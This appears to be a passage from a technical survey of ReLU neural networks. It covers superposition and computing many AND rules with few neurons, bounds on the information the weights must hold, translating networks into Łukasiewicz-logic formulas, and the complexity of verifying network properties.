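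Research on depth already accounts for precision, as in Krishnan and Mossel's work on bit inputs and the MAX_n bounds in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth*. Requiring a program to write out the network also limits the number of bits. He and Papakonstantinou prove that the problems solvable in polynomial time are exactly those computed by networks that a polynomial-time program can print, one for each input length.

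The length of the full list avoids these objections. This length includes 2 log W bits for the position of each non-zero weight plus the bits of its value. Precision size leaves out the positions, which make up most of the list when weights are short. When every weight has the same format, such as 8 bits, the length of the list depends only on W and grows with it, so counting non-zero weights ranks networks in the same order as counting bits.

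## Computing many rules with fewer neurons than rules

A layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons if only a few input bits can be 1 at the same time. The obvious construction uses one neuron for each AND. Using fewer neurons does not reduce the amount of information the weights must hold.

### Storing more bits than dimensions

Two numbers can store three bits if at most two of the bits are 1. Each bit has a unit vector in the plane, with the three vectors at 120° to each other, and the stored point is the sum of the vectors whose bits are 1. The dot product of the stored point with a bit's vector shows whether that bit is 1. If one bit is 1, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −1/2. If two bits are 1, their dot products are both 1/2 and the third is −1. A threshold of 1/4 therefore recovers all three bits. If all three bits are 1, the vectors sum to zero, which is also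 the stored point for three zeros.

Researchers call this superposition: a layer represents more features (here, bits) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The cost is interference, the amount that one feature adds to another's reading. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, state a lower bound on it. If F features share d dimensions and each reads 1 on itself, the average squared interference is at least

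(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For the three arrows this bound is 1/4, which they achieve exactly. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions it is 0.009, or about 0.095 before squaring. Interference of that size is harmless when few features are present, because a cut-off removes it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of dimensions needed to store m features grows only like log m if the number of features present at once is fixed.

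### The ANDs of all pairs in one layer

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must make the AND of every pair of m bits available at once, when at most s of the bits are 1. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

One construction uses a layer of d neurons with random connections. Each neuron connects to each input with probability p. All connections have weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs one less than the number of its inputs that are 1, or zero if none are. The average output of the neurons connected to both of two particular inputs approximates the AND of those inputs.

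If both inputs are 1, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1, so the reading is never too low. It can be too high because of the other inputs:

| the pair | what each neuron in the average outputs | average error |
|---|---|---|
| both are 1 | 1 plus the number of other 1s it reads | (s − 2)p |
| one is 1 | the number of other 1s it reads | (s − 1)p |
| neither is 1 | the number of other 1s it reads minus 1, if positive | at most about s²p²/2 |

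A small p therefore keeps the errors small, but each pair must share enough neurons for the average to be reliable. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m/√d. Each pair then shares about p²d = log⁴ m neurons at any width, and p shrinks as d grows. For fixed s, every reading is within ε of the right answer once d is about log⁸ m/ε². The required width grows more slowly than any power of m, although the number of ANDs grows like m².

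### A layer of 14 neurons for 28 ANDs

A small layer can use chosen connections instead of random ones. Number eight inputs from 1 to 8, and let 14 neurons read these groups of four, with weights 1 and bias −1:

1234, 1256, 1278, 1357, 1368, 1458, 1467, 2358, 2367, 2457, 2468, 3456, 3478, 5678.

Every pair of inputs occurs in exactly three groups. The reading for "1 and 2" is the average of the neurons 1234, 1256 and 1278. By symmetry, the readings depend on how many inputs are 1:

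| inputs equal to 1 | pair with both 1 | pair with one 1 | pair with neither 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 4 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 or 2/3 |

A cut-off of 5/6 gives all 28 ANDs correctly if at most three inputs are 1. It fails with four because a pair with only one 1 then has a readout of 1, the same as a pair of 1s when all other inputs are 0.

The layer has half as many neurons as there are ANDs, but it uses more non-zero numbers. It has 70 in the neurons and 84 in the readings, or 154 in total, compared with 112 for one neuron per AND.

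The saving in neurons grows with the number of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, of which at most three are 1, and each of 2,000 neurons reads each input with probability 1/4. Each pair of inputs then shares about 125 neurons. A pair's reading is at least 1 when both its inputs are 1, and about 1/2 on average when only one is. There are about 5 × 10^11 ways to choose a pair with a single 1 and two other inputs that are 1. For each, a standard tail bound puts the chance that the reading reaches 1 at no more than 2 × 10^(−14). With about 99% probability, a random wiring therefore gets all 499,500 ANDs right on every allowed input, using one neuron for every 250 ANDs. Reading all the ANDs takes about 62 million weights, whereas a network with one neuron per AND needs two million in total.

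The general formula gives a much larger number. With logarithms to base 2, log⁸ m is about 97 million for 1,000 inputs, far more than the number of pairs. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues put it at 2.5 × 10^10, which is below the 5 × 10^11 pairs, but the factor 1/ε² raises it above the number of pairs if ε is 0.1.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

In a deep network, the inputs to a layer may themselves be stored in overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues handle this with a single weight matrix that reads each input and then applies the random wiring. Each neuron also picks up interference from the stored inputs, and the width rises to √m, up to logarithmic factors.

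Errors then accumulate from layer to layer. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. A network of width about m^(2/3) s², up to logarithmic factors, can then compute a circuit with m gates per level and any polynomial number of levels, using two layers per level. This works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most s gates per level are 1. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from computing single gates to computing many small networks inside a larger one.

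Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find how wide the stored vector must be if each AND has a threshold unit of its own. They assume random directions and k randomly chosen features present out of m. To get every AND right with high probability, the best choice of threshold needs a width of

k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

For ten features present out of a million, the formula gives about 1,400 dimensions. This figure is rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and m/k. Requiring the expected number of errors to vanish as well raises it to about 1,500. The two criteria differ because the ANDs share features, so one unlucky draw can cause many errors at once. Such draws can be too rare to matter for the chance of a perfect result and still account for most of the expected errors. Both figures are tiny compared with the 5 × 10^11 threshold units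 that take the vector as input.

### Why the inputs must be sparse and the readings inexact

The constructions need both sparse inputs and some tolerance for error in the readings. In the 2,000-neuron layer, when s inputs are 1, the reading for a pair with only one input equal to 1 averages (s − 1)/4. At s = 5 this average is 1, which is also the reading for a true pair when all other inputs are 0, so no fixed cut-off separates true pairs from false ones.

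A better network design is unlikely to remove the need for sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute m′ ANDs on arbitrary inputs with noticeably fewer than m′/log m′ neurons.

Without a cut-off, weighted sums of the 14 neurons cannot read every AND exactly, even on inputs with exactly two 1s. The eight-input layer has 28 such inputs, and each makes a different AND true. Exact readings would therefore form a 28-by-28 identity matrix, which has rank 28, but weighted sums of 14 neurons form a matrix of rank at most 14. The bound that Borobia and colleagues state also applies here, and it implies a typical error of at least 0.19. The 14-neuron layer's typical error is 0.25. A cut-off turns these inexact readings into exact answers, but it is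 nonlinear, so later layers that need each AND as an exact 0 or 1 must use neurons to apply it.

### How much information the weights must hold

Adler and Shavit study what a network needs to compute a list of m′ ANDs chosen from all pairs of m inputs. They fix the architecture, so the parameters alone determine which list the network computes, and different lists need different parameters. A counting argument like the one for single rules then shows that, for almost all lists, the parameters take at least log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible lists.

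For 1,000 two-input ANDs over 1,000 inputs, with the outputs in a given order, the bound is about 18,900 bits, or 19 bits per AND, which is enough to specify one pair out of 499,500. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound falls to about 10,400 bits. The bound holds for any depth, activation function or wiring. Packing many numbers into long weights can reduce the number of neurons and wires, but not the number of bits required.

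In general the bound is of order m′ log m′ bits. If a network has a constant number of square layers with n neurons each and a constant number of bits per weight, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, such a network can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features. In the example, one square layer of 8-bit weights needs at least 49 neurons to hold 18,900 bits.

The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. The proof then uses only lists of ANDs that differ from each other on more than twice that share, so the network still agrees with one list better than with any other, as in an error-correcting code, and its parameters identify the list. The share has to be measured on the inputs that make one of the chosen ANDs true because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network that always outputs 0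 could otherwise do well. For 1,000 ANDs out of 499,500, such a network would be right on 99.8% of all inputs with two 1s.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks close to the bound, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters averaging a constant number of bits each. These networks are exact when at most two inputs are 1, and they can be chained. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed every neuron in it. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set and compute the AND of two inputs on the neurons their sets share. Separate sets per AND work well when each input appears in few ANDs. For inputs that appear in many, Adler and Shavit switch to sets per input. If up to v inputs can be 1, the network grows by a factor of order v 2^v log m, where v 2^v is 10,240 for v = 10.

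The layer of Hänni and colleagues can be far narrower than √m′ without violating the lower bound, because "all pairs" is one fixed list and a short program can generate the wiring. Information about which pairs were chosen is needed only when something reads particular ANDs from the layer. The weights that pick out 1,000 pairs must then hold the 19 bits per pair.

A narrow layer can therefore make many rules available. Rewriting the 2,000-neuron layer as logic with one rule per neuron would miss nearly all of the 499,500 ANDs it makes available. The number of bits in the weights, including the weights applied to the layer's outputs, is a better guide to how many independently chosen rules a network can hold. It is less useful for a list with a pattern, such as "each input AND the next one", because such a list has a short description however many rules it contains.

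In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of neuron count separately from that of weight count. They split neurons into sparser ones without adding non-zero weights. Accuracy on Boolean tasks rose, most of all where many features had shared each neuron, and even random splits gave much of the gain. Extra neurons therefore help at a fixed number of non-zero weights because they reduce interference between features.

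### Reading the rules off the weights

Being able to read a rule from a layer is weak evidence that the layer exists to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases already makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The AND of two inputs can be read by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights on those inputs have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the others, with suitable scaling.

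*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found that training produces a similar scheme. In a simplified version, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.25 and the bias is 0.05. For a given pair of inputs, let A be the output of neurons with weight 0.1 on both, C the output of neurons with −0.25 on both, and B and B′ the outputs of the two mixed kinds. If all other inputs are 0, then 4(A + C − B − B′) is exactly the AND of the pair. When both inputs are 1, for example, A is 0.25 and the rest are 0. Every neuron helps to compute every AND, so no rule has its own small group of neurons. The network has 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, with about 100,000 weights into the neurons and 10 million in the readout.

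When a network uses a different set of neurons for each AND, this is easier to see in its weights, because both inputs of an AND have the same pattern of weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for this pattern in small trained networks. One network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and learned an OR of eight ANDs that used each input once. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights. One pair of inputs shared six neurons, and one neuron responded to four ANDs.

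This gave a simple method for recovering the formula without running the network. The method pairs each input with the one whose first-layer weights, in absolute value, correlate most closely with its own. With enough training data, it almost always found every pair. It relies on each input belonging to exactly one AND, so it does not directly apply to formulas whose rules share inputs.

The networks in that work fell far short of the theoretical capacity. Adler and colleagues tried hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons on formulas with four inputs per AND. Training error appeared once there were as many ANDs as neurons. They attribute this to a lack of room for the overlapping patterns.

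## Translating a ReLU network into formulas of logic

Comparing the weights of different inputs recovers a formula only if the network has the expected shape. A more general method translates any ReLU network on a bounded range of inputs, but into a logic whose statements can be partly true. In Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. Its connectives are:

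| connective | written | truth value |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | ¬x | 1 − x |
| strong OR | x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) |
| strong AND | x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) |

For truth values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary NOT, OR and AND. The word "strong" distinguishes the OR and AND here from the maximum and minimum, which the logic can also express. Maximum and minimum act as OR and AND on bits too.

Strong AND (⊙) is the AND neuron max(0, x + y − 1) applied to real inputs. Strong OR (⊕) is the earlier OR formula, 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). Replacing each ⊙ or ⊕ with its ReLU expression therefore turns any Łukasiewicz formula into a ReLU network.

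Some familiar laws of logic fail when truth is partial. If x is 0.7, then x ⊙ x is 0.4, so "x and x" is a stronger claim than "x", and repeating a variable acts as a weight.

### Translating small networks by hand

For inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, x − y) equals max(0, x + (1 − y) − 1), which is x ⊙ ¬y, or "x and not y". The neuron max(0, 2x − 1) equals x ⊙ x, or "x and x".

The XOR network, max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1), takes one more step because its first neuron can reach 2, and no truth value exceeds 1. That neuron equals (x ⊕ y) + (x ⊙ y), so the whole network computes (x ⊕ y) − (x ⊙ y), which is

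(x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y).

The formula (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y) is the textbook formula for XOR, "x or y, and not both". Setting y equal to x gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which is the tent function.

In the six-neuron network from the first section, the neurons c and r are always 0 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the network translates to y ⊙ ¬(y ⊙ ¬x), whose truth value is the smaller of x and y. The single neuron for AND translates to x ⊙ y. Like the two networks, the two formulas agree on bits and differ when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1.

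### Which functions have a formula

McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1 is the truth value of some Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights and outputs between 0 and 1 compute exactly these functions. Because the coefficients must be integers, no formula has the constant value 1/2 or the value x/2.

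Networks with non-integer weights need a richer logic. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds division by whole numbers, and its formulas express the piecewise-linear functions with rational coefficients. Riesz Łukasiewicz logic adds multiplication by any fixed number from 0 to 1, and its formulas express those with real coefficients.

The usual translation into rational logic finds a common denominator s for a neuron's weights and replaces the neuron with the average of s neurons that have integer weights. 32-bit arithmetic stores 0.1 as 13,421,773/134,217,728, so a single weight of 0.1 turns one neuron into more than 134 million. Riesz logic expresses 0.1x in one operation, but the formula then contains the weights as numbers, which makes it look more like the network and less like a statement of logic.

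### An algorithm for extracting formulas

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives an algorithm for this translation that works for any number of inputs. The algorithm first replaces each ReLU neuron with neurons that apply clip(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), so that every value in the network is a truth value between 0 and 1. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum t never exceeds 3 becomes clip(t) + clip(t − 1) + clip(t − 2).

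It then translates each clipped neuron by removing one unit of weight at a time. If f is the neuron's weighted sum plus bias, and x has a positive weight in it, then

clip(f) = (clip(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(f − x + 1).

For f = 2x + y − 1, the smaller neurons are clip(x + y − 1) and clip(x + y), so the formula is ((x ⊙ y) ⊕ x) ⊙ (x ⊕ y). At x = 0.8 and y = 0.1, both the neuron and the formula give 0.7. For a negative weight, the algorithm rewrites clip(f) as ¬clip(1 − f), which reverses the sign of every weight.

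Finally, it substitutes the formulas of each layer into those of the next. The result is a single formula for the network.

Each step of the translation removes one unit of weight and leaves two smaller neurons to translate, so the formula can contain up to 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. A neuron with n weights of 1 and a bias of −j gives exactly C(n + 1, j + 1) − 1 occurrences, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is n for AND and OR. For "at least 10 of 20 bits are 1" it is 352,715, although two ReLU neurons with 44 non-zero weights and biases in total can compute the rule.

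Depth also affects the length of the formula. The tent formula contains x four times, so applying the tent s times gives 4^s occurrences of x. For five applications, the deep network has ten neurons and its formula has 1,024 occurrences. Computing the same function with one hidden layer takes 32 neurons with weights of 32, and the clipped neuron clip(32x − 15) alone gives about 1.17 billion occurrences. Much of that length comes from the translation method. Zhang and Bölcskei cite another procedure for single-input neurons that produces formulas whose length grows only with the square of the weight.

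They also tested the algorithm on random formulas with 4 to 14 variable occurrences, which they turned into networks and translated back. From deep networks, the algorithm recovered formulas almost as short as the originals, but from networks with one hidden layer it produced much longer ones. This is weak evidence about trained networks, because the deep networks were gate-by-gate copies of short formulas, so extraction mostly reversed the construction.

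### When two networks compute the same function

Chang proved in the 1950s that a short list of axioms is complete for Łukasiewicz logic. If two formulas have the same truth value for every input, then finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. Most of the axioms are familiar, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x and x ⊕ ¬x = 1. A less familiar one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

Written as a network, the axiom is max(0, x − y) + max(0, y) = max(0, y − x) + max(0, x). Both sides equal the larger of x and y.

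*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, also by Zhang and Bölcskei, extends Chang's theorem to networks. Two non-degenerate ReLU networks with integer weights and outputs between 0 and 1 compute the same function on the unit cube if and only if one can be transformed into the other using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic. Versions for rational and real weights use the axioms of the richer logics.

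Non-degenerate means that the network has no obviously redundant neurons:

- every hidden neuron is on for some input;
- every hidden neuron is off for some input;
- no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of the layer below;
- every hidden neuron has a non-zero outgoing weight.

The six-neuron network does not meet the conditions because neuron c is never on. Deleting c and r fixes this without changing the output on the unit cube. A smaller equivalent network exists whenever one of the conditions fails, but checking whether a neuron deep in a large network ever turns on can require a hard search.

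The theorem covers changes that act on several layers at once. The networks max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) agree for every real x, but the first has two hidden layers and the second has one. Changes within single layers can't turn one into the other, because they never alter the number of layers. Networks with the smooth activation tanh have no equivalences of this kind, since all their equivalences come from reordering neurons and flipping signs, according to earlier work by Vlačić and Bölcskei.

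The proof is short given Chang's theorem. By definition, "the axioms turn one network into the other" means that they turn one extracted formula into the other, and the formulas along the way need not correspond to layered networks. Much of the paper's own work is keeping track of the architecture, which a single long formula loses. For instance, two networks of different shapes that both compute max(0, 6x − 5) give six copies of x joined by ⊙, with the brackets in different places. The paper instead keeps one formula per neuron, arranged in the network's layers, and proves that the formulas and their arrangement determine a non-degenerate network exactly.

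### The comparison with Shannon's circuits

Zhang and Bölcskei model their approach on Claude Shannon's work of 1938 on circuits of electrical switches. In Shannon's scheme, switches in series form an AND, switches in parallel form an OR, and every circuit has a Boolean formula. An engineer can then simplify the circuit by algebra. In their example, the formula

x3 and ((x2 and not x1) or (not x1 and x2))

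describes a circuit with five switches. The two brackets are the same, so three switches are enough.

The Łukasiewicz axioms can prune a network in the same way. One of their networks has the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

Reordering the second bracket puts x next to ¬x, and x ⊙ ¬x is always 0, so the branch is 0 and only the single neuron x ⊙ y remains. Each step of such a derivation is an identity that a computer can check, so the derivation proves that pruning did not change the function.

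A fixed set of rewriting rules reduces every Boolean formula to a standard form given by its truth table. Equivalent circuits reach the same standard form, which yields a derivation from one to the other. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Łukasiewicz logic. An exhaustive search through derivations would eventually connect two equivalent networks, but it would never stop if the networks differed. A better way to decide whether formulas A and B are equivalent is to check whether "A if and only if B", whose truth value is 1 − |A − B|, equals 1 for every input.

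If two networks only need to agree on inputs of 0 and 1, the logic gains the axiom x ⊕ x = x, which turns it into Boolean logic. The formulas y ⊙ ¬(y ⊙ ¬x) and x ⊙ y are then interchangeable. Similar axioms cover inputs on an evenly spaced grid, such as the fixed-point numbers that some hardware uses. Two networks can therefore be provably equivalent in 8-bit arithmetic and still differ on real inputs.

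### Formulas no larger than a polynomial

The extracted formula can be exponentially longer than the network. Clipping replaces a neuron that can reach the value M with about M neurons, so a weight of one million, which takes only 20 bits to write down, can produce a million copies. Substitution then repeats a neuron's formula wherever a later formula uses it, as in the tent example.

An older approach lists the linear pieces of the network's function and joins them with minima and maxima. In its basic form, it goes through every combination of neurons being on or off, about 34 billion for a network with 35 hidden neurons.

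*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) gives a translation that avoids all of this for networks with rational weights, inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs clipped to the same range. The translation runs in polynomial time, so the size of the formulas is polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the network.

A neuron whose output can reach M can be rescaled instead of split. Its output is divided by M and the weights applied to it are multiplied by M, so the number of neurons stays the same. For example, suppose two hidden neurons compute a = max(0, (4/3)x − y) and b = max(0, x − y + 1/2), and the output is clip(a + b + 1/2). The largest possible values of a and b are 4/3 and 3/2. After rescaling, the hidden neurons compute clip(x − (3/4)y) and clip((2/3)x − (2/3)y + 1/3), and the output neuron has weights 4/3 and 3/2. For x = 1/8 and y =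 1/2, both versions return 5/8.

The translation also introduces a new variable H for each neuron's output. A side formula states that H is equivalent to the neuron's formula, and later neurons refer to H, so each neuron's formula appears only once. Repeated doubling handles large weights. To add up 1,000 copies of a formula, for example, ten variables stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 copies, and six of them add up to 1,000.

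Side formulas can also create fractions without a division operator. The formula "Z if and only if not Z" is a contradiction in Boolean logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic it is fully true exactly when Z = 1 − Z, so requiring it to be true forces Z to be 1/2. Similarly, requiring "Z if and only if not (Z ⊕ Z)" to be true forces Z to be 1/3.

The translation produces a variable for each output and a list of side formulas. Whenever the inputs have their given values and every side formula is fully true, each of these variables equals the corresponding network output. This does not contradict McNaughton's theorem, which concerns a single formula in the input variables alone.

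Preto and Finger ran their program on random networks with up to ten hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the average running time stayed below five seconds. In tests on smaller networks, the program was faster than both older methods. The theorem assumes exact fractions, but the program rounds weights to fractions with limited numerators and denominators, so its formulas can describe a network slightly different from the original.

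### Logics for other kinds of network

The results so far require outputs between 0 and 1, but Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, let neurons take any real value. They use Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational number from 0 to 1. They prove that it has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights, up to scaling. The scaling is necessary because truth values must lie between 0 and 1, so a formula represents the network's values after a linear map has brought them into that interval. The added constants are also necessary, because plain Łukasiewicz logic does not match these networks even with scaling.

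In 2023, Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto took a different approach and used Boolean network logic to describe networks that run on floating-point numbers. This logic consists of rules that repeatedly update Boolean variables, such as "A becomes true if B is true and C is false". According to Heiman and colleagues, the 2023 work covers recurrent networks, which feed their values back in as inputs, and a later paper covers feedforward ones.

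This works because a floating-point number is a fixed-length string of bits. Each bit of a neuron's new value is a Boolean function of the bits of its inputs, so a set of rules can compute it. These rules can describe the program that actually runs, including its rounding errors, which Łukasiewicz formulas leave out. They also break the arithmetic into very small steps. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of logic gates, and every weight needs a multiplication.

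### What the translation is good for

An exact formula lets automated reasoning software work on the network. Preto and Finger report that earlier work had already used Łukasiewicz logic to express whether a network can reach a certain output and whether small changes to an input can change its answer. Those methods needed more compact translations to handle large networks, and the new construction supplies them.

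Translating a network into Łukasiewicz formulas does not make questions about it easy to answer. Deciding whether a formula can be fully true is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is always fully true is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does either in polynomial time in the worst case. A solver for the formulas still has to handle the combinations of neurons being on or off, which now appear as cases of the minimum or maximum in each connective.

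An exact translation may also be no easier to read than the network. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people cannot necessarily interpret large formulas. Their largest random networks have 50 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and about 25,000 weights, and the formulas must encode all of these weights. The translation does not include a search for a simpler rule that the network might follow.

Extraction can turn a small network into a long formula. The folding network for the parity of 16 bits has 36 non-zero weights and biases. Its first neuron adds up the bits, giving a value of up to 16, so extraction splits it into 16 clipped neurons, whose formulas contain 131,054 variable occurrences in total. A tree of XOR formulas expresses the same rule with 256 variable occurrences, although the corresponding network of XOR gates is larger, with 105 non-zero weights and biases.

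## How hard it is to check a rule against a network

Verification means deciding whether a given network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set. The property might be a rule such as "if the first two bits are 1, the output is above 1/2". This is a narrower task than translating the network into logic, which describes everything it computes. Testing can find a violation, but it can't rule one out unless it covers every input. There are already about a trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and testing every real number is impossible.

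### NP and coNP

The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. When the inputs are bits, "Does this network ever break the rule?" is in NP, because an input that breaks the rule certifies a yes. coNP contains the problems in which every no-answer has such a certificate. "Does this network always obey the rule?" is in coNP, because an input that breaks the rule certifies a no, but there is no obvious short proof of a yes.

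A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. The standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of three literals and a literal is a variable or its negation. No polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT is known. The 2026 algorithm mentioned earlier is subexponential, which is a weaker guarantee.

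### A network that contains a 3SAT formula

Any 3SAT formula fits into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause uses the earlier OR formula, with 1 − x for "not x":

min(1, sum of its literals) = 1 − max(0, 1 − sum of its literals),

which takes one neuron. For "x1 or not x2 or x3" the neuron is max(0, x2 − x1 − x3).

If the inputs are bits, a true clause is worth 1 and a false clause 0. Real inputs open a loophole. When every input is 1/2, every clause has the sum 3/2 and is worth 1, whatever the formula. The network therefore subtracts a penalty for each variable,

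x − max(0, 2x − 1),

which equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that. In other words, it is the distance from x to the nearest bit.

The output is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties. With m clauses, it can't exceed m, because no clause is worth more than 1 and no penalty is negative. It equals m only if every clause is true and every penalty is 0, which means every input is a bit. The output can therefore reach m exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

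If no assignment satisfies every clause, the output stays at or below m − 1. Rounding each variable of any input to the nearest bit gives an assignment that makes some clause false. The value of each literal in that clause then equals its variable's distance to the nearest bit. Let D be the sum of these three distances. The clause's value is at most D, and the penalties total at least D because the three variables are different, so together they contribute at most 0. The other m − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each.

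So an algorithm that decides whether the network's output is at most m − 1/2 on the whole unit cube also decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable. Verification is therefore coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The network is also very sparse:

| part | neurons | non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| each clause | 1 | at most 5 |
| each variable | 2 | 5 |
| output bias | 0 | 1 |

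A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 600 neurons and at most 2,501 non-zero weights. A fully connected layer of the same size would have 60,000 input weights alone. Every weight except the output bias is an integer between −2 and 2. If the inputs can only be bits, the penalties are unnecessary, and 400 neurons with at most 2,001 non-zero weights are enough. A network with few non-zero weights has a short description, but questions about the function it computes can still be hard to answer.

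*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that checking such networks exactly remains hard when random noise upsets the exact balance of their weights. Its construction turns a formula with m clauses into a network with four neurons per clause, each with at most three inputs. The network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. It is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, and the largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30. Soltanalian adds independent random noise with standard deviation 1/2048 to every weight and bias. With probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), this noise is too small to change the answer. An exact checker that ran in polynomial time on average over the noise,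 for every starting network, would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for all of NP. The theorem concerns the worst starting network and does not show whether typical trained networks are hard to check.

### An activation pattern as a certificate

When inputs are real numbers, an activation pattern can serve as a short certificate that a network violates a rule, even if the violating input might take very many digits to write down. The pattern uses one bit per neuron to record whether it is on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the output and the sum inside each neuron are linear in the input. The conditions that the neurons match the pattern, that the input lies in the allowed set and that the output breaks the rule then become linear inequalities, and linear programming decides in polynomial time whether any point satisfies them all.

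The six-neuron network from the start of this report breaks the rule "the output is at most 1/2 when x and y are between 0 and 1". The pattern on, on, off, on, on, off shows this, because under that pattern the output is x, and the inequalities 1/2 < x ≤ y ≤ 1 have solutions, such as x = 0.8 and y = 0.9.

If a network violates the rule, some failing input has polynomial length. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves this bound directly, which an earlier argument did not do. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and verifying that the rule holds is coNP-complete.

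ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them a network computes a single affine function, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions become linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. Questions about small changes to the weights are harder. The paper proves that, even without ReLUs, one such question is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

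### Restricting the network

Several groups have looked for the simplest networks that are still hard to check. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the solver Reluplex in 2017, proved hardness for a single hidden layer, but with more outputs than inputs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the first version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, proved it for one layer with simple specifications, and separately for networks whose weights can take only a few values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved it for one hidden layer and one output, and its theorem holds for every input region that contains an open set, however small, while the 3SAT network above covers only the unit cube.

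Many real networks have few inputs, but checking every linear piece of one can still be impractical. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear pieces. Solving a linear program on each takes polynomial time if d and h are fixed, with an exponent that grows with both. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, is a standard test for verification software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe each network as having five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. With 50 neurons per layer, the bound is about 10^51 pieces.

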